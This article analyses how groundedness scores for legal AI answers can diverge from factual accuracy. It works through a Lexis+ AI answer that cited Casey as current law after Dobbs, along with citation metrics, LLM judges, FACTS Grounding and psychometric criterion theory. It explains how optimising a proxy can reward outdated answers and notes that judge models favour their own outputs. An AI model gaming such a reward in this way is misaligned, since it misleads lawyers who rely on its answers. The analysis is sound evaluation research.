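# Criterion adequacy in AI evaluation: source groundedness and factual accuracy in legal AI

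## Groundedness, accuracy and what a criterion is

Criterion adequacy, in the evaluation of AI systems, is the degree to which improving the score that developers optimise also improves what users need from the system. The phrase is descriptive, not a settled technical term. Developers want a score that they can compute easily many thousands of times, but an expert may need an afternoon to judge the quality that users care about. In legal AI, one convenient score is groundedness, the degree to which the documents supplied to the model support an answer's claims. A lawyer, however, needs a correct statement of the law that governs the client's question.

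### A supported answer that misstated the law

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) describe asking Lexis+ AI which standard of review (the test by which a court judges whether a law is constitutional) applies to abortion regulations under the U.S. Constitution. Lexis+ AI is a research assistant that the legal publisher LexisNexis introduced in October 2023. An early preprint by Magesh and colleagues reproduces its answer, which said that the governing standard was "currently" the undue burden test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 U.S. Supreme Court decision. Under that test, a regulation is unconstitutional if it puts a substantial obstacle in the path of a woman seeking an abortion before the fetus is viable. The tool linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, an Iowa Supreme Court decision, as authority.

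The undue burden test was no longer federal law when Lexis+ AI gave its answer. More than a year earlier, on 24 June 2022, the U.S. Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* and held that rational-basis review applies. Under that far more lenient test, a law passes if the legislature could rationally have thought that it would serve a legitimate state interest. The link in the answer was still sound, because *Reynolds* is a real case that no court had overturned, and its judges did describe the *Casey* test.

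Several Iowa decisions are named *Reynolds*, and the published answer omits the rest of the citation. It most likely refers to the Iowa Supreme Court's *Planned Parenthood of the Heartland, Inc. v. Reynolds*, decided on 17 June 2022, one week before *Dobbs*. The answer's wording matches Justice Mansfield's statement in that case that, for now, the *Casey* test "remains the governing standard". He was writing about the Iowa Constitution, while the question to Lexis+ AI concerned the federal one. But his opinion also opens with an account of federal law, accurate on the day he filed it, in which *Roe v. Wade* and *Casey* are the two landmark cases and undue burden is the test before viability.

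Suppose a careful paralegal or an automated scorer now checks the answer against its source. The checker takes each claim, opens *Reynolds* and looks for a passage that supports it. One passage covers the origin of the undue burden test, and another identifies the test as the governing standard. The nearest thing to a warning is a remark that the U.S. Supreme Court has an important abortion case pending. The fact that makes the answer wrong is in *Dobbs*, which the checker has no reason to open. When Magesh and colleagues graded answers by hand, they often found that the reason for an error lay outside the cited document, because a later case had superseded it or because it had never controlled the question.

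A stricter checker might fairly object to the word "currently", since an opinion from June 2022 cannot establish what the law was a year or more later. But legal authority is always older than the question, so the same objection would rule out nearly every legal answer, including the correct ones. To reject *Reynolds* and keep a sound precedent of the same age, the checker needs information about what courts did later.

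The example doesn't show how often this happens. Magesh and colleagues asked the question in a trial run, before they fixed the questions for their study, and left it out of their results. LexisNexis has since released a newer version of the product, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the study because it appears to cover older versions. Only the structure of the error matters here, and it doesn't depend on the version. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. Anyone who looks up an invented case will discover the error, but a lawyer who clicks the link in this example finds a genuine opinion with a supporting sentence in it.

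### The legal ideas involved

American courts decide cases partly by following precedents, which are earlier decisions that later courts are expected to follow. The binding part of a precedent is its holding, the court's ruling on the legal question it had to decide. A judicial opinion also includes the facts, the parties' arguments, and accounts of other cases. In 2022, the Iowa court held that the Iowa Constitution contains no fundamental right to abortion. In its remarks about *Casey* as federal law, it was reporting what another court had held.

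A precedent binds within a jurisdiction, the territory and body of law over which a court has authority. The U.S. Supreme Court has the last word on the federal constitution and the Iowa Supreme Court on Iowa's, so the same sentence can be right under one and wrong under the other. For example, *Dobbs* ended the undue burden test as federal law in 2022, but an Iowa trial judge still applied it under the state constitution in 2023. He relied on the "governing standard" sentence, from a part of the Iowa Supreme Court's 2022 decision that only three justices, less than a majority, had joined. In *Planned Parenthood of the Heartland, Inc. v. Reynolds* (2024), the Iowa Supreme Court reversed him and adopted rational-basis review for Iowa as well. If the question had been about Iowa, the answer from Lexis+ AI would therefore have been defensible at the time.

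A higher court reverses a lower court's judgment in the same case, whereas a court overrules an earlier case by declaring that its rule is no longer law. Lawyers call a case good law as long as no later decision or statute has displaced it on the point for which they cite it. They check this with a citator, a service that records how later courts have treated each case and flags cases whose authority is in doubt. LexisNexis's citator is Shepard's, and Westlaw's is KeyCite, which uses a red flag to mark a case that is no longer good law on at least one point.

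*Reynolds* carried a positive Shepard's symbol in the answer's list of citations. The symbol was correct because no court had overruled *Reynolds*. But a citator symbol applies to a single case, and the answer depended on one case's discussion of another. Checking the entry for *Casey* should have exposed the error. Magesh and colleagues saw no red-flagged cases among the citations in the answers they graded, but they did find answers that discussed such cases without citing them, which a filter on citations alone would miss.

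### The score and the goal

A training criterion is the score developers use to train a system or to select among its outputs or versions. The deployment criterion is the property that matters when people rely on the output. A proxy is a measure used in place of the property someone cares about, so a training criterion is a proxy whenever it differs from the deployment criterion. A proxy can fall short by leaving out part of the goal or by measuring things unrelated to it.

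Whether a criterion is adequate always depends on the conditions of use. Between 17 and 24 June 2022, the Lexis+ AI answer, including its link, would have been a correct statement of federal law. It became false on 24 June, but *Reynolds* supported it as much as before, so a groundedness score would not have changed. Such a score may work well for doctrines that have been stable for decades but badly for those that a court has just changed.

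For legal research, the deployment criterion is factual accuracy, or correctness, which means that the answer agrees with the rule that governs the question at that place and time. Magesh and colleagues grade a response as correct if it is factually right and relevant to the question, and as incorrect if it contains any false information. They count a partial answer with no errors as correct, and a refusal or an irrelevant answer as neither correct nor incorrect.

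The *Casey* answer illustrates what a groundedness score would have missed. It is not evidence that LexisNexis trained Lexis+ AI on groundedness, because the company has published little about how it built the product.

Groundedness and correctness can combine in four ways:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), which established it. | Undue burden is the current federal test for abortion regulations, with a citation to *Reynolds*. |
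| **Not grounded** | The Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), a case about police questioning. | Collateral that a lender takes back counts as a return of part of the stolen loan, with a citation to *Robers v. United States* (2014), where the Supreme Court held the opposite. |

The two same-sex marriage answers are hypothetical examples from Magesh and colleagues' grading guide, but Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research actually produced the *Robers* answer.

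An increase in groundedness can raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. Let *a* be the share of answers that are grounded and correct, *b* the share that are grounded and incorrect, and *c* the share that are correct but ungrounded. The groundedness rate is *a* + *b* and the accuracy rate is *a* + *c*, so they share only *a*. If developers turn unsupported errors into supported correct answers, both rates rise. If the model only adds proper citations to answers that were already correct, groundedness rises and accuracy stays the same. If the model replaces a correct answer learnt in training with an outdated one from a supplied document, groundedness rises and accuracy falls.

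### Two meanings of "grounded"

The table uses "grounded" as computer scientists do, to mean that a response adheres to the documents supplied, whether or not those documents are right or relevant. Magesh and colleagues deliberately depart from that usage and call a response grounded only if its key propositions make valid references to relevant legal documents, meaning the governing case law. If a retrieval system supplies an opinion from the wrong jurisdiction and the model follows it, the answer is grounded in the computer-science sense. Magesh and colleagues would call it misgrounded, their word for a claim that cites a source that does not support it or does not apply. They call a claim with no citation ungrounded.

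They also grade groundedness only for correct answers, so their scheme has no category for the top right-hand cell of the table. They define a hallucination as any response that is incorrect or misgrounded. The *Casey* answer counts as one because it is incorrect, and they don't check whether its source supported it. That is sensible if the aim is to warn lawyers, but it means we can't tell from their hallucination rates how many wrong answers faithfully followed a source.

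Vendors tend not to distinguish the two meanings. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) quotes Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw at Thomson Reuters, as saying that his company's tools reduce hallucination by bringing the model "the right material that's grounded in truth". Dahn assumes that the system has found the right material, which is the step that failed in the *Casey* answer.

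The computer-science sense of groundedness is more useful than the legal sense for judging a training criterion. The legal sense already requires that the authority govern the question, so it would probably go together with accuracy. It is also harder to apply, because the grader has to know the law. A machine can score groundedness in the narrower computer-science sense by comparing two texts, and experiments can test whether it tracks accuracy.

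### How a grounding score enters a system

All three commercial products that Magesh and colleagues tested use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which supplies a language model with documents. A retriever searches a large collection for a few documents that seem relevant to the question, usually by similarity of text, and the model then writes an answer from them. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam. Asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model without retrieval relies on what it learned in training, whereas a RAG system looks the case up. Relying on textual similarity is a weakness in law because a document can closely match a question even after the law has changed. For example, a long discussion of the undue burden test resembles a question about abortion standards just as closely after *Dobbs*, which rejected the test, as before it.

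Developers can then train the model to use its documents better. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer and receives a number as its reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. The number often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to score outputs, for instance on human judgements of which of two answers is better. A reward model for groundedness would score how well the supplied passages support each claim. Developers can also use such scores without further training, by having the system write a dozen answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. In both uses, the score is the training criterion.

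With *Reynolds* as the supplied document, the *Casey* answer would have scored well under this kind of reward. A model that answered from memory that *Dobbs* had replaced the test would have scored lower, because the supplied document did not support that claim. Better retrieval only partly solves this problem. If both *Dobbs* and *Reynolds* were supplied, the right and wrong answers would each have a supporting passage, and a score based only on support could not distinguish between them.

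## How groundedness is scored and used in training

Programs that score groundedness usually split an answer into claims, pair each claim with passages from the supplied documents, judge whether the passages support the claim, and combine the judgements into one number. Researchers do each step differently, so the same answer can receive quite different scores.

### Scoring one answer

Take a longer, invented version of the *Casey* answer, and suppose that the retriever supplied three passages from court opinions older than *Dobbs*. In passage 1, a judge explains that *Casey* adopted the undue burden test, defines the test, and notes that states could still ban abortion after viability if they made exceptions for the woman's life and health. In passage 2, the judge calls undue burden the governing federal standard and mentions that *Casey* dates from 1992. In passage 3, the judge recalls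 that *Casey* upheld a 24-hour waiting period. The model then writes five claims:

| Claim | Cites passage | Do the cited passages support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In 1992, *Casey* adopted the undue burden test. | 1 and 2 | Yes, together | Yes |
| 2. A regulation fails the test if it puts a substantial obstacle in the path of a woman seeking an abortion before viability. | 1 and 3 | Yes, passage 1 alone | Yes |
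| 3. Undue burden is currently the federal standard. | 2 | Yes | No |
| 4. *Casey* upheld a 24-hour waiting period and struck down a rule that wives must notify their husbands. | 3 | First half only | Yes |
| 5. *Casey* let states ban abortion after viability, except to protect the woman's life or health. | None | No citation, but passage 1 supports it | Yes |

The simplest score is the share of claims that any supplied passage supports:

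supported share = supported claims ÷ all claims = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, defined two measures that depend on the citations as well. They used them in ALCE, a benchmark for how well models cite. Citation recall is the share of statements that their own citations, read together, fully support:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60

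Claim 5 now fails because it has no citation, and claim 4 fails because passage 3 covers only half of it. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute something:

citation precision = citations that count ÷ all citations = 4 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67

A citation counts if its statement passed the recall test and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation c is irrelevant if it can't support its statement s alone and the other citations in the set C can support s without it. Formally, φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1, where φ(P, s) is 1 if the passages P support s and 0 if they don't. By this rule, passage 3 is irrelevant to claim 2. Both citations for claim 1 count, because the claim needs passage 1 for the test and passage 2 for the date. Some researchers combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, the citation F1, as in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed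 Large Language Models* (2024). In this example, the F1 is 0.63.

Other schemes give partial credit. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) award 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. To save money, they judge only the first passage that each sentence cites. Under their scheme, the answer has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60. A grader who fails any answer with an unsupported claim would give it zero. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), the same outputs from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model had a citation precision of 65.2% by the ALCE formula and 79.1% by the paper's own.

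Four of the five claims are true, so the share of true claims is also 0.80, but they are not the same four that the sources support. The groundedness score gives full marks to claim 3, the false claim that answers the lawyer's question, and deducts marks for claim 4, which is true.

### Who judges support

Gao and colleagues used TRUE, a textual entailment model with 11 billion parameters, to do the judging. A textual entailment model predicts whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. TRUE agreed with human annotations 85.1% of the time on citation recall and 77.6% on citation precision.

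A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to decide whether the passage supports the claim. Thakur and colleagues tested one, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on answers from 45 entries to a track of TREC, a long-running series of search technology evaluations. Human assessors trained by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology labeled the same sentences. Choosing among three labels, GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on 56% of 6,742 sentence–passage pairs. For another 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that rise may only reflect people's tendency to go along with a label they have already seen.

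GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors. Where the assessors worked from scratch, they found no support in 35% of pairs, while GPT-4o found none in 18%. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-judge 537 of the disputed pairs. Among the disputed pairs that had been assessed from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. The assessors had sometimes missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. At other times they marked full support where the passage offered none, and Thakur and colleagues suspect that they were relying on what they already knew. A lawyer grading legal answers could easily make the same mistake, and the score would then partly reflect whether a claim is true, not just whether the source supports it.

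The human and automatic judges agreed much more on whole systems than on single answers. Their rankings of the entries had a Kendall's tau above 0.79, where 1 means an identical order. Mistakes tend to cancel out in an average over many answers, so GPT-4o may be good enough to compare two products and still be unreliable on a single answer. Training uses the scores of single answers. Random mistakes partly cancel out there too, but if the judge is consistently lenient towards one kind of answer, the model will learn to produce more of it.

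### Judges tested on legal answers

In *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024) at Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, compared methods for judging the groundedness of legal answers. They used 573 research questions that staff had put to Casetext, a legal research service, in sales demonstrations and tests. GPT-4 had answered the questions from retrieved cases, statutes and commentary, and legal professionals had confirmed that the retrieved text supported the answers.

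Trautmann and colleagues created ungrounded answers by having GPT-4o make small changes to the grounded ones. In one grounded answer, a party's duty to preserve documents ends when the litigation is resolved or when the party no longer reasonably anticipates litigation. GPT-4o replaced the second condition with the filing of a motion to dismiss. The full collection has 1,558 answers, of which 316 form the test set.

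The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for recognising grounded answers and the F1 score for recognising ungrounded ones, so a judge can't score well by approving every answer.

| Method | How it works | Macro-F1 on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Compares numerical representations of answer and source sentences | 0.493 |
| HEM V1 | An entailment model built to detect hallucinations | 0.592 |
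| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | A small classifier trained on the legal data | 0.615 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One prompt asking for a verdict | 0.712 |
| GPT-4o | One prompt asking for a verdict | 0.755 |
| DeepEval claim verification | Three model calls: extract the source's claims, extract the answer's claims, compare | 0.774 |

Trautmann and colleagues' headline score of 0.80 comes from the development set, which they had also used to tune their methods. The test score of 0.774 is therefore the better estimate. Even the best method misclassified more than a fifth of the test answers. On the development set, the three-call method took 26.1 seconds per answer, against 2.2 seconds for GPT-4o.

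These figures may not carry over to errors that arise naturally, since one model made all the alterations and was also one of the judges. It matters more for legal accuracy that professionals had checked the grounded answers in the collection for support in the retrieved text, so an answer like the one about *Casey* could have passed as a good example. Trautmann and colleagues also sort errors into types that they illustrate with false statements of law, such as a wrong date for *Brown v. Board of Education*, but they label only whether an answer departs from the supplied text.

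Another Thomson Reuters group has since tried scoring against a standard closer to the truth, an answer written by expert attorneys. In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) split each answer into elements and have a language model check them against the expert answer. On 100 answers to 20 questions, their scores had a correlation of 0.78 with lawyers' grades, compared with 0.38 for RAGChecker, an existing tool that compares claims. Both tools had access to the expert answers, so the gap doesn't measure the difference between support and truth. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to deriving separate criteria for each question. An expert answer is an imperfect standard too, because a model may lose marks for citing a valid authority that the expert left out.

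### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding is a general benchmark from Google that covers legal, financial, medical and other documents. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 1,719 prompts. Each prompt contains a request, a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an instruction to answer from the document alone. A response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support.

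Jacovi and colleagues found that a judge model's error rate depended heavily on the wording of its prompt. When they asked GPT-4o for a single verdict on the whole response, it passed 94% of the responses people had labelled ungrounded. A prompt that made it label each sentence and quote an excerpt reduced that to 53%, and the prompt they eventually chose reduced it to 32%. However, with the chosen prompt GPT-4o also rejected 17% of grounded responses, up from 1%.

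The current version, FACTS Grounding v2, dates from December 2025 and keeps the same prompts. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) replaced the three original judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and tested the new judges on 320 human-labeled responses. Both had a macro-F1 of about 65%, but their F1 scores on ungrounded responses were only 46% and 50%.

The following counts are calculated from the published rates. People labelled 252 of the 320 responses as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the ungrounded responses and rejected 42 of the grounded ones, while GPT-5 passed 22 ungrounded responses and rejected 69 grounded ones. A judge that approved every response would have been right 79% of the time, more often than either model, but would have missed all 68 ungrounded responses.

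Gemini 2.5 Pro led the December results with 74.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Newer models have since replaced most of these. The judges make enough mistakes that a one-point gap means little, and the published margins of error, about two points, don't appear to account for those mistakes.

### Where the score enters a system

Developers can start using a groundedness score when they choose training examples. They have a model write many answers, score each one, and fine-tune the model on those above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.75 on the supported share, the five-claim answer would stay in the training set with its false claim.

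They can also build preference pairs, each with two answers to one question and a label for the better one. Training on such pairs makes the preferred kind of answer more likely relative to the other. If a groundedness score supplied the labels, the outdated *Casey* answer would be labeled better than a correct one from memory. A reward model trained on thousands of such labels would learn the same preference, along with any other biases of the original judge.

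Jacovi and colleagues cite earlier work that used reinforcement learning to train summarisers with feedback from an entailment model, and they warn that training for factuality can reduce a model's creativity and novelty. DeepMind used human judgements to train GopherCite, a 2022 system that backs its answers with quotations. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) uses rewards to train models to cite sources.

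Reranking selects among finished answers without changing the model's weights. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. This raised citation recall but left correctness mostly unchanged. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, average citation recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8%, while correctness went from 40.4% to 40.2%. On ELI5, which draws its questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, citation recall rose from 51.1% to 69.3% and correctness fell from 12.0% to 11.4%. On QAMPARI, whose questions ask for lists, both rose slightly.

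Part of the improvement in support was also illusory. Human raters found that reranking raised citation recall on ASQA by 4.6 points, but the automatic score rose by 8.6. Picking the answer with the highest score favours answers whose scores happen to be too high, even with only four to choose from. On ELI5 the two figures were closer, at 8.9 and 10.2 points.

Developers can also use groundedness scores to check finished answers and models. Trautmann and colleagues propose generating a new answer or having a person review the original when the score is low. Before a release, a developer can compare versions of a model on a benchmark such as FACTS Grounding and choose the one that scores higher. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, runs the benchmark's evaluations and keeps some of the prompts private to make it harder to tune a model to the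 test.

### The case for groundedness

The main advantage of groundedness is that a scorer doesn't need to know the right answer. A judge can mark an answer about Iowa abortion law as grounded just by comparing it with the text the system retrieved, whereas marking it as correct requires finding out what Iowa law is. The same scorer therefore works on questions that no expert has answered, which will be most of the questions users ask.

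Scoring groundedness with a model also takes far less time than expert evaluation. Yu and colleagues estimate that a legal expert needs around 45 minutes to evaluate one response properly. At that rate, scoring four candidate answers to each of 10,000 questions would take 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work. GPT-4o would need about a day at the 2.2 seconds per response that Trautmann and colleagues measured, and a developer could run many copies at once.

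A support check is good at catching fabrications. If a model makes up a case or attributes a holding to the wrong court, the retrieved passages will usually contain nothing to support the claim. The altered answer about preserving documents is harder to catch because it reads as smoothly as the original. A careful comparison with the source still reveals the error, but someone reading only the answer would have to know the rule already to notice it.

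In law, groundedness is also valuable in itself, not only as a proxy for accuracy. However accurate the model is, a lawyer needs an authority to cite for a proposition in a brief, and she has to read it before relying on it, so a correct answer without an authority leaves much of her work undone. A link to a supporting passage replaces a long search with a few minutes of reading. This helps even when the answer is wrong, provided that the passage or a citator gives her a chance to notice the error.

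Rewarding a model for making claims that its documents support is reasonable when the documents are reliable and the law is settled. Most departures from the documents will then be mistakes, and a model that sticks to them will usually be right.

### Errors in the scorer

Partial support is hard for every kind of judge to score. An entailment model outputs only yes or no, so Gao and colleagues' version can't identify a passage that supports half a sentence, and its precision scores are lower than human ones as a result. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence with two citations, one that supports the whole sentence and one that supports only its second claim. The ALCE formula marks the second citation as redundant, although a reader might well find it useful. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake in Thakur and colleagues' study, where it sometimes labelled a sentence as partially supported when it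 merely shared a theme with the passage.

Paraphrase can mislead a scorer because a faithful restatement may share few words with its source, while a false one may share nearly all of them. This is probably why measures of textual similarity performed near chance on Trautmann and colleagues' data, where the altered answers kept most of the original wording. Language-model judges handle meaning better but still make mistakes. In one of Thakur and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o failed to distinguish the police from security specialists, and legal rules often depend on distinctions that small.

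Length, style and which model wrote the response can also affect groundedness scores. Long passages can exceed an entailment model's input limit, so the supporting sentence may get cut off. Short, vague answers can score well without being useful. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The response was that the company had faced challenges that affected its revenue, which is useless even though the document fully supports it. They therefore added a check for whether a response addresses the request, which lowered scores by 1 to 5 percentage points. Gao and colleagues found that a system that simply copies out the top retrieved passage and cites it gets an almost perfect citation score, so they rely on separate measures of fluency and correctness to catch this. The judge models in the first version of FACTS Grounding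 rated their own outputs about 3% higher on average than those of other models.

Better prompts, better judges and extra checks can reduce all of these errors. These fixes would not change the verdict on claim 3 in the five-claim answer, because passage 2 does support that claim and the scorer made no error.

FACTS Grounding builds this separation into its rules. Jacovi and colleagues require a model to leave out outside knowledge even when it conflicts with the document, so a model that read passage 2 and added that *Dobbs* had overruled *Casey* would lose marks. This rule is sensible for testing faithful reading, but if it were used as a reward to train a legal research tool, it would penalise the tool for including the information the lawyer most needed.

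The wider FACTS suite also includes tests of factual questions, and models can rank very differently on these than on grounding. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on grounding, 57.1% on questions answered from memory and 74.8% on questions answered with web search. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on grounding, 30.7% from memory and 60.0% with web search. A grounding score is therefore a poor guide to which model will answer more factual questions correctly, though these results don't show that grounding harms accuracy, because the tasks differ in more than one way.

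Gao and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving ChatGPT the same questions with and without retrieved passages. On ELI5, its answers covered 12.0% of the reference claims with passages and 18.6% without them. The answers from memory had a citation recall of only 15.5%, compared with 51.1% for those written with passages, even after a program had searched for a passage to match each sentence. Gao and colleagues found that irrelevant passages had distracted the model, and that its answers from memory were often correct but resembled nothing the retriever had found. The passages helped slightly on ASQA, but on ELI5 a developer who chose between the two set-ups by citation recall would have picked the less accurate one.

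## When a proxy can stand in for the goal

Psychologists who select people for jobs faced this difficulty long before developers began scoring AI systems. An air force wants pilots who will do well in combat, but it has to judge its selection tests by something it can observe sooner, such as which cadets pass flight school. Psychologists call a measure of success a criterion, and the difficulty of finding a good one the criterion problem. *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) reviews 75 years of work on it, starting in 1917.

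### Immediate, intermediate and ultimate criteria

During the Second World War, a U.S. Army Air Forces psychology programme selected aircrew and assigned them to jobs. The psychologist Robert L. Thorndike edited *Research Problems and Techniques*, the programme's account of its procedures and problems. In his textbook *Personnel Selection* (1949), he then sorted criteria by how close they come to the real purpose. The ultimate criterion is the complete final goal, which for a pilot might be years of effective service. An intermediate criterion, such as ratings in advanced training, comes earlier and covers part of that goal. An immediate criterion, such as passing the first flying course, is available soonest.

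Thorndike called a criterion relevant to the extent that success on it depends on the same things as success on the ultimate criterion. Since nobody has measurements of the ultimate criterion, people have to judge relevance largely by thinking about what the job requires.

A groundedness score is an immediate criterion for legal AI. A lawyer's grade of an answer's correctness is closer to the purpose, which is to give the client sound advice, but it is still an intermediate criterion because a correct answer may address the wrong question. Bechtoldt (1951) noted that when selection happens in stages, the criterion at one stage can serve as a predictor for the next. Groundedness would then predict lawyers' grades, which would in turn predict good advice.

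Each link needs its own evidence, and two strong links don't guarantee that the first measure correlates strongly with the last. Suppose groundedness has a correlation of 0.8 with lawyers' grades, and the grades have a correlation of 0.8 with the quality of the advice the client eventually gets. The correlation between groundedness and the quality of the advice could be anything from 0.28 to 1, because the part of the grades that groundedness predicts may not be the part that predicts the quality of the advice.

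### Deficiency and contamination

In *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, Brogden and Taylor (1950) complained that psychologists insisted on validating their tests but gave little systematic thought to how they built their criteria. They distinguished several ways a criterion can go wrong. A criterion is deficient if it leaves out part of the goal, and contaminated if it includes something unrelated to it. If a factory rates machinists by the number of parts they make, the rating is deficient because it ignores defects, and contaminated because machinists with newer machines can make more parts.

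Groundedness is an incomplete measure of legal accuracy. A claim taken from a supplied passage is true if the passage supports it and states the rule that governs the question today. A groundedness score measures only whether the passage supports the claim. In the five-claim answer about *Casey*, the passage supported the claim that undue burden is currently the federal standard, but it did not state the current rule.

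The score is also contaminated by the judge, for example when a model scores its own outputs higher, and by the retriever. The true claim about the two rules in *Casey* would have received full marks if the retriever had returned a longer excerpt as passage 3.

Brogden and Taylor also described scale-unit bias, which occurs when equal increases on the measure do not reflect equal progress towards the goal. For example, correcting the citation for the waiting period might raise a score about as much as removing the false claim about the current standard. Removing the false claim matters more to a lawyer because it could decide the case, whereas the corrected citation is a convenience.

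A better judge reduces contamination but not deficiency, and optimisation affects the two differently. If length contaminates a score, training can produce longer answers that are no better. When a score omits whether the law is up to date, training can make answers less current to improve anything the score does measure.

### When more grounded answers mean more correct ones

Let *g* be the share of answers that are grounded, *v* the accuracy of the grounded answers and *u* the accuracy of the rest. Overall accuracy is then

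accuracy = *gv* + (1 − *g*)*u*

If *v* and *u* stay fixed, raising *g* changes accuracy by *v* − *u* per unit. More groundedness helps if grounded answers are more accurate than the others, and hurts if they are less accurate. The following numbers are invented:

| | *v* | *u* | Accuracy at *g* = 0.70 | Accuracy at *g* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled law | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Recently changed law | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.305 |

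In the second row, most of the documents predate the change, so an answer that follows them is usually wrong. A model answering from memory does slightly better because its training data may include the newer rule. The improvement in groundedness that raises accuracy by ten points in settled law lowers it by two and a half points here.

A developer who looks only at average accuracy may never notice that the answers on changed law have become worse. If a tenth of the questions concern changed law, overall accuracy still rises from 64.5% to about 73%. It rises as long as fewer than four-fifths of the questions concern changed law. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, similarly warns that a predictor used in hiring may improve outcomes in one part of an organisation and harm them in another.

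The formula is exact, but the assumption that *v* and *u* stay fixed is strong. In an example with 100 answers on settled law, 70 are grounded, of which 56 are correct, and 30 are not grounded, of which 12 are correct. If training then makes 25 of those 30 grounded, 20 of the 25 must be correct to reach the table's accuracy of 0.78, up from 10 before training. That could happen if the model starts to base its answers on its documents. But if it only learns to attach a suitable passage to what it would have written anyway, 10 are still correct, overall accuracy stays at 68%, and *v* falls from 0.80 to about 0.69.

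Training can also raise *v*, for instance by teaching the model to read a passage more carefully. If *v* rose to 0.85 while *g* reached 0.95, accuracy would be about 83%. With subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after training, the whole change is

change in accuracy = (*v*₀ − *u*₀)(*g*₁ − *g*₀) + *g*₁(*v*₁ − *v*₀) + (1 − *g*₁)(*u*₁ − *u*₀)

Developers can estimate the first term before training by having experts grade a sample of existing answers. To measure the other two, they have to train the system and grade its new answers.

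### Why a correlation doesn't settle the matter

A correlation between a proxy and the goal in a system's existing outputs does not show whether training on the proxy will improve the goal. Among the 100 answers on settled law, groundedness and correctness have a correlation of about 0.39. That figure describes the answers before training, so it would be the same whether training then added ten correct answers or none.

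In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, the economist George Baker (1992) considers an employer who can't base a worker's pay on the employer's real objective and has to use another performance measure. Such contracts generally fail to produce the best possible incentives, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. How well a measure works depends on whether the actions that raise it also raise the employer's objective, and by how much.

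A simplified version of the model makes this precise. In a given situation, one unit of effort raises the measure by *x* and the goal by *y*. The employer pays a bonus *b* for each unit of the measure, and effort *e* costs the worker *e*²/2. A worker who knows the situation chooses *e* = *bx*. Averaging over situations, the employer does best with

*b* = average of *xy* ÷ average of *x*²

This formula depends on how effort changes the measure and the goal, not on their levels or the correlation between those levels. If effort tends to raise the measure in situations where it does nothing for the goal, the best bonus is small. If *xy* is negative on average, the employer should pay no bonus.

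To apply this formula to the invented figures for legal questions, suppose that effort always raises groundedness by one unit (*x* = 1) and that *y* is 0.40 in settled law and −0.10 in changed law. If a tenth of the questions are on changed law, the best bonus is 0.35. Now suppose that support is twice as easy to find for an outdated rule, because judges spent decades restating it. In changed law, *x* is then 2 and *y* is −0.20, and the best bonus falls to about 0.25, although the mix of questions is the same. Training a language model is similar in that it strengthens behaviour that raises the reward, and most easily the behaviour that raises it most, although the model doesn't weigh wages against effort as a worker does.

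Several changes to a model's behaviour would raise its groundedness score, with quite different effects on accuracy:

| Change in behaviour | Likely effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model uses a controlling case that it previously overlooked in its documents. | Rises |
| It finds passages for claims it was already making. | None |
| It drops every claim that its documents don't support. | Rises if the claims were false, falls if one was a true warning that a court had overruled the rule |
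| It follows an outdated passage where it used to rely on newer knowledge from training. | Falls |

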